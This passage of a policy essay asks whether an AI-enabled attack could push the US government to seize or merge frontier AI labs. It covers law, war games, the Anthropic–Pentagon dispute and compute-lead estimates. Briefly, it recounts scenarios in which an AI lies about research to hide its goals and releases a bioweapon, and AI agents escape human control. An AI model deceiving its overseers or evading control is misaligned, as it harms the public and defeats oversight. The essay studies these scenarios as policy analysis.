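Spending on defence has fewer opponents. OpenAI wants public investment in AI for detecting outbreaks, protecting networks and responding quickly to attacks, so that defenders improve faster than attackers. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND said that most of the dangerous thresholds in biology had not yet been crossed, and recommended several layers of safeguards that reinforce one another. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defence because some weapons, especially biological ones, are much easier to make than to defend against. Defenders may do better in computer security, since a company can use AI to find and fix flaws in its software before attackers find them.

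Governments could add an inexpensive safeguard outside the AI industry by requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Belfer Center calls this screening a major gap because American rules cover federally funded research, but not every private company that sells synthetic DNA. A person with perfect instructions for making a virus would still need the material, and a screening law would apply whether the instructions came from OpenAI, a Chinese model or a textbook.

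A government could instead limit open weights, the route to misuse that a merger would do least to close. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicts that once AI masters hacking, governments will restrict open models unless developers can guarantee that nobody can train them to hack. Guerra is more worried about openly available biological tools and data, many of which come from universities, than about the tools that drug companies keep to themselves. A rule aimed only at frontier labs would miss the open tools. Limits on open weights would be hard to enforce, however, because American law can punish an American who publishes weights but can't stop a Chinese company from doing so. The federal government has also been funding open models of its own.

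Some people who want public ownership have little interest in preventing terrorism. Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, but he wants to nationalize it because its rich owners are becoming part of the security state and their products threaten white-collar jobs. He would use the Defense Production Act and pay the owners nothing. Readers mistook the proposal for a bailout, partly because France had paid heavily for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. Aschenbrenner also wants to end private control of the most powerful AI, but he would hand it to the security state that Ackerman distrusts. An attack might unite the two camps for a vote in Congress, but they would then disagree about what the project should do.

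Partial ownership has more influential supporters. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own half of the large AI companies, and R Street cites reports that senior Trump officials have held early talks with labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about acquiring shares or splitting profits. R Street rejects these ideas and prefers broad taxes and general regulation. It warns that officials with a stake will use it for politics, as when the administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. Officials with similar power over AI companies could influence what the models tell people.

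### What the companies and forecasters expect

Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through scenarios for the aftermath of a disaster. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, and many insiders expected something of the kind by October 2027. OpenAI told Curi that it doesn't treat these scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

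The companies are mainly trying to educate members of Congress, so that they can influence the laws Congress passes afterwards. The planners assumed that Democrats would do well in the November elections and would try to shut AI down quickly. They also expected that divisions within the party, the economy's dependence on building data centres, and open models that nobody can recall would make this difficult. Curi mentions a ban, a pause and a compulsory "kill switch" for advanced systems, which has support in both parties, but doesn't mention a merger. This is only modest evidence against a merger, because executives have reason to keep quiet about losing their companies, though they would also have more reason than anyone to prepare for it.

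A Democratic aide told Curi that the parties can cooperate in a real crisis, as they did over COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crash. The crash is also a precedent for takeovers. Officials took a stake of nearly 80% in the insurer AIG, put the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac under government control, and helped arrange the sale of the failing bank Bear Stearns to a competitor. But these companies were close to collapse. A lab that had lost its customers and investors after an attack might be too, while its healthier competitors would not.

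AI 2027, the best-known scenario of government involvement in AI, does not begin with a terrorist attack either. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, which in February 2027 shows officials a model that hacks almost as well as the best people. An aide gives the president options up to full nationalization, but technology industry advisers say nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and the president only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract. Chinese spies then steal the model, and the White House places military and intelligence staff on the lab's security team.

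The theft brings tighter control but no merger. Later in AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying about research that might expose its hidden goals, and the news leaks. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down, and the government combines the leading American projects to give OpenBrain more computing power and brings in outside researchers to make the AI safe. In the other, OpenBrain races on, and the AI itself eventually releases a biological weapon. The merger therefore comes from fear of misaligned AI and of China, two of the reasons Aschenbrenner gave, and terrorism plays no part in it.

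Kokotajlo and colleagues were mainly worried about misalignment, so it drives the plot of their scenario. They also left open whether an early terrorist might get a small boost from AI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and worked on the scenario, says the team does not predict full nationalization. They expect the labs to end up like uranium miners, private but strategically important.

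### What officials did in war games

Tabletop exercises come closer to showing what officials would do under pressure. Participants play cabinet members, hear about an imaginary crisis and recommend a response. Girven of RAND reports that the organization ran 52 sessions in a year, using nine AGI scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours.

In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, players meet twice as the president's senior security advisers. A cyberattack has taken over self-driving cars, drones, and water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. A week later in the game, the players learn that the culprits are AI agents that have escaped human control and are spreading around the world. RAND ran the two-hour game four times in 2025. The player counts in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and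 colleagues, 2025) add up to 50, with 17 current or former government officials and the rest analysts.

The players' choices depended on whom they blamed for the attack. They saw an attack by China as an act of war. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China, and if the AI had acted alone, they wanted China's help in locking down networks immediately. They could not prepare for war with China and cooperate with it at the same time, so they asked above all for a quicker way to trace attacks.

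Smith and colleagues listed seven capabilities and five plans that the players wanted, including backup systems for hospitals and banks, a private channel to Beijing and a way to shut down selected machines. The list did not include taking over the AI labs. The players wanted the labs' help, because most people who understand AI work there. This is evidence that a government would not automatically rush to merge the companies. However, the scenario involved a rogue AI, not a company's product that terrorists had bought, and the researchers were looking for gaps in the government's preparations, not asking the players about nationalization.

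Exercises using a biological scenario had similar results. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten with 119 participants for *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and armed groups race to get similar weapons. Players gave top priority to better outbreak monitoring. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models, as limits on open weights do, or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, as ordinary police work does.

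The exercises have also left out attacks of intermediate size. The Robot Insurgency attack kills 26 people before the second meeting, while O'Prey and Teran's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes an exercise at Munich in February 2025 in which extremists use AI to engineer a virus that kills 60 million. An exercise in which an attack killed several thousand Americans, as on 11 September, would tell us more about a government takeover of the labs, since the government would still be working normally and the public would be angry enough to demand something drastic.

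RAND also tested the race with China on its own. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of a scenario in which Beijing starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. An American company then says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Aschenbrenner expects a merger in a similar situation. Players often recommended more investment, looser energy rules, access to secret government data for the labs, and a framework for working with them. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, and accepted that this would mean bypassing normal procedures. A player with that view might come to favour a merger even without a terrorist attack.

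*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France had to respond to criminals using a popular AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the scenario, the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the officials lost the leverage they had over the first model.

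Even in the first round they found it hard to act against the developer, because doing so would have meant admitting a failure of their own and damaging a company the country had made a strategic asset. They also depended on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was, because they had no reliable way to test it themselves. A government that owned its country's only frontier project would have better access to the facts, but it would have even more to lose by admitting that criminals were using its model, and it would have no other lab to turn to.

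## Whether a government could seize the labs and keep them working

To merge the labs successfully after an attack, a government would need the legal power to do it and a way to keep them making good models. American law already gives a president a lot of power over AI companies, though probably not enough to merge them against their will. Keeping the labs productive may be harder than seizing them, because much of their value lies in what their employees know, and employees can resign.

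### What the Defense Production Act allows

In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act only to collect information from the labs. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that a different part of the Act contains much stronger powers. A priority order makes a company serve the government before other customers, and officials use these orders regularly, including for software. The Act also lets a president make a company accept a contract it doesn't want, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Officials used allocation to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War, but presidents have rarely used it since, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

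The government could bring the country close to a single project by allocating computing power, without changing who owns the labs. A lab can't train a model without chips, so if officials ordered cloud companies to give their computing power to one lab, the others would soon fall behind. No president has tried anything like this with AI, and the labs that lost access would certainly sue.

A misuse catastrophe would easily count as a matter of national defence, which the Act defines to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. That condition has never been much of an obstacle anyway. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the definition to subsidize industries they favour. Congress has to renew most of the Act every few years. The extension in force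 during the Anthropic dispute ran to September 2026, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reports that the administration was announcing new uses a month later.

The Act doesn't let a president take over a company. The original 1950 law allowed the president to requisition equipment and materials, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

### The steel mills and the price of a lab

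In April 1952, with a strike about to halt steel production during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. Less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3, in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, that Truman had no authority to do so. Two laws at the time allowed the government to seize property under certain conditions, but the government's lawyers admitted that those conditions had not been met.

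Courts now treat Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion as the standard test. Under it, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. When Congress has said nothing, Jackson thought the outcome would depend more on events than on legal theory. Congress has neither authorized nor clearly forbidden a takeover of AI labs, so a president who seized them the week after a massacre might have a better chance than Truman did. The labs' lawyers would reply that Congress once gave presidents a requisition power and deliberately let it lapse.

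A section of the 1948 draft law, still in force, might help a president seize the labs. It allows the president to order goods for the armed forces from any plant able to make them, and to take over the plant if the owner refuses. Lawyers would have to argue over whether a data centre is a plant and whether a trained model counts as an article or material.

The safer course is to ask Congress for authority. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a law passed the year before. Congress then set the terms of compensation, and the owners got their railways back in 1920. The need for new legislation is probably the legal obstacle that an attack would reduce most, because a frightened Congress can act within weeks, as it did after the September 11 attacks in 2001.

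Even after an attack, the government would have to pay for any labs it seized. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", normally market value, when the government takes private property for public use, and this covers trade secrets as well as buildings. If the government took four labs worth, say, $500 billion each, it would owe $2 trillion, more than a quarter of what it spent in 2025. It wouldn't have to pay at once, because owners can sue for compensation after a seizure, and that can take years.

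A fall in the labs' value after the attack could reduce the compensation the government owed. When the government took a stake in AIG in 2008, a large shareholder sued. In 2015 a judge found that officials had exceeded their authority but awarded nothing, because the shares would have been worthless without the government's loan. An appeals court later threw out the finding against the government. If an attack ruined a lab, its owners might also be owed nothing. But if officials had driven down the lab's value with threats, its owners would ask the court to ignore that drop.

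Banning a dangerous product costs a government much less than buying it. In 1887 the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed a brewer nothing for outlawing beer, though his brewery lost most of its value. Congress could probably restrict the most dangerous AI models without paying for them if it only wanted to prevent misuse, but it would have to pay if it wanted the government to own and use them.

### Why a merger needs antitrust cover

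The labs might also agree to merge, or officials might press them into it. Antitrust law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition and agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. So a joint training run with shared secrets and one release date could be illegal even if the labs stayed separate companies.

A president could tell federal antitrust officials not to object, but state governments, customers and rival companies can also sue, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Companies cannot defend themselves by showing that officials encouraged them. In the 1930s a group of oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high, then argued in court that federal officials had known about it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that even tacit official approval would not have given the companies immunity, because Congress had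 not granted any.

The labs already know how easily such a suit can start. The Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in September 2026. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. They will have to prove that there was an agreement and not just a shared opinion, which may be difficult. In a suit over a merger, the existence of an agreement would not be in doubt.

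Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts it consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The waiver Amodei wanted would cover only conversations, and nobody in this debate was asking for permission to merge.

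The Defense Production Act offers partial legal protection. It lets the government sponsor a "voluntary agreement" among companies for national defence, and companies that keep to it have a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no option less harmful to competition would serve the same purpose. Shipping companies have such agreements to supply the military with vessels in a crisis, and in 2020 the government set one up for medical supplies.

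After an attack, the labs could use a voluntary agreement to share lists of banned users, pool computing power for vaccine research or fix one another's software. Such an agreement would suit the contractor consortium on the ladder of state control, but it is a poor basis for a permanent merger, since no company has to join and each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. A full merger would therefore need an exemption from Congress or a court that accepted it as lawful. Courts sometimes allow a company to buy a competitor that is about to fail. That might permit a merger with the lab whose model the attackers had used, but not one among its healthy competitors.

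| Legal route | What it would give the government | Main obstacle | What an attack would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Existing models, ahead of other customers | Hardly any | Little, because officials already use it |
| Compelled contract or allocation | Models on its own terms, and control over who gets chips | Courts have rarely tested it | Judges would probably defer more |
| Voluntary agreement | Labs that can cooperate with less fear of antitrust suits | Labs have to agree | Labs would find it harder to refuse |
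| Seizure without Congress | The labs, at least for a few weeks | The steel ruling, and later compensation | A president might dare to try it |
| New law | Ownership, and a merger if Congress wants one | Votes and money | Votes would be much easier to find |

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 the government tested some of these powers on a lab. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous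 weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic still refused, Hegseth would either use the Defense Production Act to compel it or designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. The threats contradict each other, because together they imply that Claude is both a danger to the armed forces and essential to them.

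Rozenshtein, writing the next day, thought the legal answer depended on exactly what Hegseth demanded. If the government wanted the same Claude without the contract terms, it could argue that it was asking for an existing product on new conditions. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions were part of the product and that it sold no other version. Neither argument is certain to win, though Rozenshtein thought the law's broad wording on allocation tended to favor the government.

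Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself stopped refusing would be much harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the Act doesn't clearly let a president order a company to make something it has never made. Federal rules normally let companies reject such orders, and the Supreme Court has lately been suspicious when officials claim vast powers under vague laws. Rozenshtein compares the case to the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one judge refused to order. The government would have a stronger law to rely on this time, but Anthropic could also claim that forced retraining violated its freedom of speech, a question the courts have not settled.

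Rozenshtein also pointed out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court as long as the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. The threat didn't work on Anthropic, and Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The government then chose to punish the lab rather than compel it. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March.

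Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures within weeks and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. She also noted that on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its designation, the Pentagon official Emil Michael had told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to a deal.

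In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while reviewing it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war. The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to fear that an overly constrained model might stop working during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

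On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, warning that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by mid-November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree to a rehearing, since it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. So in early December the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic from its contracts, but Lin's ruling had struck down the wider bans. No court had decided whether the Defense Production Act covers the terms on which a lab sells its model.

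A few weeks of war made one appeals court reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon, and a mass-casualty attack on American soil would probably make courts more reluctant. But that case concerned whom the Pentagon may refuse to buy from, and judges give the government far more freedom to choose its suppliers than they would to seize a company.

The government has also found quicker tools than the Defense Production Act, such as export rules. Anthropic obeyed the June rules on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a court fight, and the government lifted them on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Such rules can keep a model off the market but can't make a lab build a better one.

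### Why a coerced lab might fall behind

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, thinks that winning in court would be the easy part. The essay sets the legal questions aside, assuming that a determined government will find a way, and follows an invented dispute in which officials get everything they ask for but end up with a lab that is no longer worth controlling.

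The government starts with access to an existing model, which is out of date within a few months. Officials come back for the newest one and find that it refuses some military tasks because of how the company trained it. After a legal fight, they compel the lab to retrain it. The retraining takes twice as long as usual because employees stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves.

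Then three or four senior researchers leave within a month. No one has written down much of what they know, such as which experiments are worth running or why an earlier training run failed. Their managers have to reorganize the teams, which slows down projects unrelated to the government. As evidence that such teams are hard to replace, jhallard cites Meta, which hired star researchers from its competitors for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up with the leading labs when the essay appeared in 2026.

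Financial problems turn the slowdown into a crisis. Labs sign contracts for tens of billions of dollars of computing power, expecting investors to keep funding them. Once investors think the government might take a lab's best work, they value the company less, and it struggles to pay for what it has ordered. The government steps in with loan guarantees and asks for board seats, security clearances and reports in return. Employees' shares lose value, so those who joined for the money leave as well. Customers switch to competitors, and the lab loses the income and user data that helped it improve. jhallard's scenario ends with the government controlling the company while the best models are elsewhere.

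The Anthropic dispute partly supports the financial part of the argument. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm after the designation, and that the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. But there's no sign that the lab slowed down. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, less than six weeks after Hegseth's ban, and officials were soon discussing how to use it.

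This doesn't refute the argument, mainly because Anthropic refused to give in, but also because the injunction limited the damage. Staff may well work harder for a company that stands up to the government. jhallard expects the first departures to follow a forced retraining, which never took place. So the dispute shows that a lab can survive government punishment, but it doesn't show how a lab would work under government orders.

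### What a mass-casualty attack would change

Employees might be more willing to help the government after thousands of deaths. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse. In 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of their competitor Anthropic. Both protests were about weapons or surveillance. After an engineered epidemic, officials would ask for help with vaccines and outbreak detection, and many researchers would volunteer. Most of the Manhattan Project's scientists stayed even after they learned that Germany had no bomb.

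Researchers' willingness to work on the project would probably not last. Many leading scientists left Los Alamos for universities within a year of the end of the war. A project that began with vaccines might move on to surveillance of possible attackers, one of the two uses that Anthropic had refused to allow. Researchers who joined in the first month could be leaving by the second year. If officials had to merge the labs' computers and software first, they would start the project's first big training run at about that time.

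Staff could leave the country more easily than the companies could. American labs depend on data centres full of chips that they can't move, and officials could use export rules to stop them sending their model weights abroad. Employees who went to China would face legal trouble. In October 2022, the American government barred Americans from helping China make advanced chips, and many American engineers stopped work at Chinese chip companies within days. The government would find it much harder to stop a researcher from taking a job in London or Toronto. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the American government can't compel anyone, so a merger that included all of DeepMind would need Britain's cooperation.

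Security rules might drive out as many people as anger over a seizure would. jhallard notes that a meaningful share of the labs' staff have work visas or a second citizenship, and a secret project would normally require security clearances. A permanent version of the June order on Fable 5 would also bar some researchers from the models they helped build.

The scenario also assumes that the government coerces only one lab, which would not be true of a merger. If officials took over every American lab at once, unhappy researchers could not join a domestic competitor, investors could not move their money to one, and customers would have fewer alternatives. A merger is therefore more likely to last than pressure on Anthropic alone. But it would slow AI development across the whole country. In jhallard's scenario another American lab can take the lead, while under a merger only a foreign lab could.

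How fast that happened would depend on the size of the American lead and the size of the slowdown. If a country is L months ahead and its progress falls to a fraction r of its competitor's, it loses the lead after:

L / (1 − r) months

jhallard put the American lead at about seven months in early 2026, and the Asia Society put it at two to three months that spring. Suppose a merged project worked at three quarters of its competitor's pace. A seven-month lead would last 28 months and a three-month lead only a year. At half the pace, they would last 14 months and six months. Pooling all the labs' chips might make up for some of the slowdown, and Chinese labs might also slow down if they could no longer learn from American models on public sale. But the shorter estimates leave very little time for a reorganization, and even the Department of Homeland Security took years to settle.

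The government could keep the labs' teams and premises as they are and change only who directs the work, much as it relied on private contractors in the Second World War. That would protect the knowledge the teams share. But several teams would still be training models in different places, so the arrangement would protect less against theft, and better security is one of the better arguments for merging.

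jhallard admits that all of this may be temporary. The labs are trying to automate their own research, and AI already writes most of their code, though people still make most of the decisions about which experiments to run. A lab that depends on 200 researchers who can walk out is hard to coerce. One that depends on 15 executives and a great many machines is more like an ordinary defence contractor, whose managers the government can replace. Officials who waited for that might take control without wrecking anything. A president facing a frightened country would find it very hard to wait.

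## Whether one national project would leave one dominant power

The fourth step of the argument is that a merged US project would become the dominant AI power. If a president got the merger past the courts and kept most of the researchers, the project would clearly dominate AI development within the United States, but the Chinese labs would still be there.

### One project in a country, an alliance or the world

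Merging the American labs into one national project would end the race between OpenAI, Anthropic and their domestic competitors, but would probably leave a race between the United States and China.

An alliance could run a project with wider reach. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes one modeled on Intelsat, the satellite organization that the United States and its partners set up in 1964. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the supply of chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train very large models outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone, but major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds. The other founders would hold 15% between them, so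 all the founders together would have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision. China could buy a share. If it refused and trained its own large models, members would cut it off from trade in AI, but it would still have its own labs and chips.

A single AI project for the whole world would be a different matter from a single national one. Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictator or an AI system, and it could be good or bad. Its defining feature is that nobody else can threaten its position. A singleton doesn't have to own the only AI project, since a treaty body able to enforce its rules on every country might also qualify.

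One state could become dominant by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, though it might choose not to use that advantage. Dominating a country that has nuclear weapons takes much more than a better AI model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. At the lower level, a state could wreck a rival's power grid with a cyberweapon, but the rival could still respond with nuclear missiles. At the higher level, which the paper calls a strategic monopoly, the state could also find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down the missiles they fired. Only the higher level amounts to a decisive strategic advantage over China or Russia.

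### What pooling the chips would buy

The easiest gain to measure from a merged project would be computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates each lab's computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. It puts OpenAI at 1.74 million at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind at 1.58 million, Anthropic at 1.19 million, Meta's lab at about 1 million and SpaceXAI at 615,000. Together they had 6.13 million, about 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's true figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million.

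To turn this into a lead, suppose that the leading project's compute grows by a factor g every year, and that a rival follows the same path some months behind. A merger suddenly multiplies the leader's compute by k. The rival then has to grow by that extra factor before it catches up, and since its compute multiplies by g^t in t years, this takes until g^t = k. The added lead is:

log k / log g years

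Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. With k = 3.5 and g = 4, the merger adds about 11 months. Other assumptions give six to 17 months.

| Assumption | k | g | Added lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five labs merge, and compute grows as fast as OpenAI's did | 3.5 | 4 | 11 months |
| Compute grows only as fast as sales of new AI chips | 3.5 | 2.5 | 16 months |
| Compute grows as fast as the largest training runs have since 2020 | 3.5 | 5 | 9 months |
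| Google DeepMind stays out | 2.6 | 4 | 8 months |
| The project stops serving customers and uses every chip for research | 7 | 4 | 17 months |
| Better methods also triple what each chip achieves every year | 3.5 | 12 | 6 months |

The faster the industry's compute grows, the less lead time a merger adds, because a rival makes up any fixed multiple sooner. Five labs together have at most five times the compute of the largest one, so if compute grows fourfold a year (g = 4), merging them adds at most 14 months.

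The government could also take other chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used 10% to 15%. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022. If the government commandeered the whole US share, k would be about five to seven and the added lead would be 14 to 17 months, but doing so would shut down nearly every other AI service in the country.

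The row for a project that stops serving customers is based on OpenAI's compute use in 2025, when about half went to research and half to its users. Cutting off a billion people would be very unpopular, even in the months after an attack.

The last row is probably the most realistic. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that improved methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by about two thirds a year. A rival benefits from these improvements too, so it closes a 3.5-fold gap much sooner than with more chips alone.

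Time lost to merging reduces the lead that the merger adds. If the reorganization stopped serious training for six months, it would cancel the estimated six-month gain. A merged project that worked at three quarters of its rival's pace would lose an added lead of 11 months in under four years, and one of six months in two years.

The calculation changes most if China merges its labs too. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, by the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, points out that progress depends on how much compute a country puts into one project, not on its total. When the piece appeared, OpenAI had 5% to 10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the team's scenario, Beijing combines 10 of China's 15 percentage points of that compute. This multiplies the leading Chinese project's compute by about ten, while the American merger multiplies OpenAI's by 3.5. If both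 sides merge, the American lead changes by log(3.5/10) / log g, so with g = 4 it shrinks by nine months. China would gain more because it has spread its chips more thinly.

An American merger that provoked a Chinese one could shrink the United States' lead. The Cairo Review doubts that Beijing would seize its labs, since they depend on elite engineers, open research and commercial customers, and a state takeover could drive these away. But Beijing could use its existing influence over computing power to direct most of it to one favoured company without seizing anything.

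### How far behind China is

China is much further behind in chips than in models. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. They used the cooling equipment in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to work out which chips probably filled them. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

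About 10% of the world's AI compute has gone to China since 2022. If Beijing had pooled every AI chip in the country at the end of 2025, it would have had roughly as much computing power as OpenAI alone was using. Chinese-made chips won't close the gap soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is held back by a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

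China looks much closer to the United States when judged by its models. The Asia Society put the lag at two to three months in the spring of 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and said it was comparable to the best American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire called it probably the most capable Chinese model. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives a more cautious estimate of several months or more. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that the lag could grow to nine months.

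These gaps are smaller than one would expect from the compute figures. A lab with 1% of the world's compute and a competitor with 5% to 10% should be 14 to 20 months apart if g = 4, yet the AI Futures Project expected China to be only three to six months behind. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter article *AI*, gives three reasons why Chinese labs have stayed close: they used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented others in data centres just outside China, and trained their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). A follower can copy much of what the leader used its compute to discover, so a lead in compute turns into a smaller lead in ability. The same would apply to any lead in compute that a merged project gained by pooling.

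In November 2026, Washington and the American labs moved to block all three routes. A state project could block distillation more thoroughly by selling no access to its best model. If the Chinese lag reached nine months and pooling added six to 11 more, the merged project would be 15 to 20 months ahead. That would be a big lead by recent standards, but less than half as long as the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted until the Soviet test of 1949 and didn't give the United States control of the world.

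### What open weights do to a monopoly

Other developers would keep publishing their models whatever a merged project did with its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months by October. With lags like these, a merged project would have a monopoly on any particular ability for about half a year.

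Open-weight models can already do serious damage. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It found the flaws by studying security fixes that Firefox's developers had written but users hadn't yet received.

The half-year estimate could be too short. American developers of open models would presumably stop publishing after a merger, and developers elsewhere might find it harder to keep up. Beijing could do the most to lengthen the monopoly by forbidding its companies to release their weights. It might well do so if it came to see the models as weapons, and an American merger would give it a reason to.

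Open weights also help small groups much more than rival states. A terrorist cell needs only one copy of a model, while a government that wants AI to run its logistics, design its weapons and staff its intelligence agencies needs millions of copies working at once and the chips to run them. Since the United States has received about seven times as much compute as China, it could run about seven times as many copies of the same model. A merged project could therefore become by far the strongest AI power and still fail to prevent another attack, which on this argument was the reason for the merger.

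### Forethought's argument about world government

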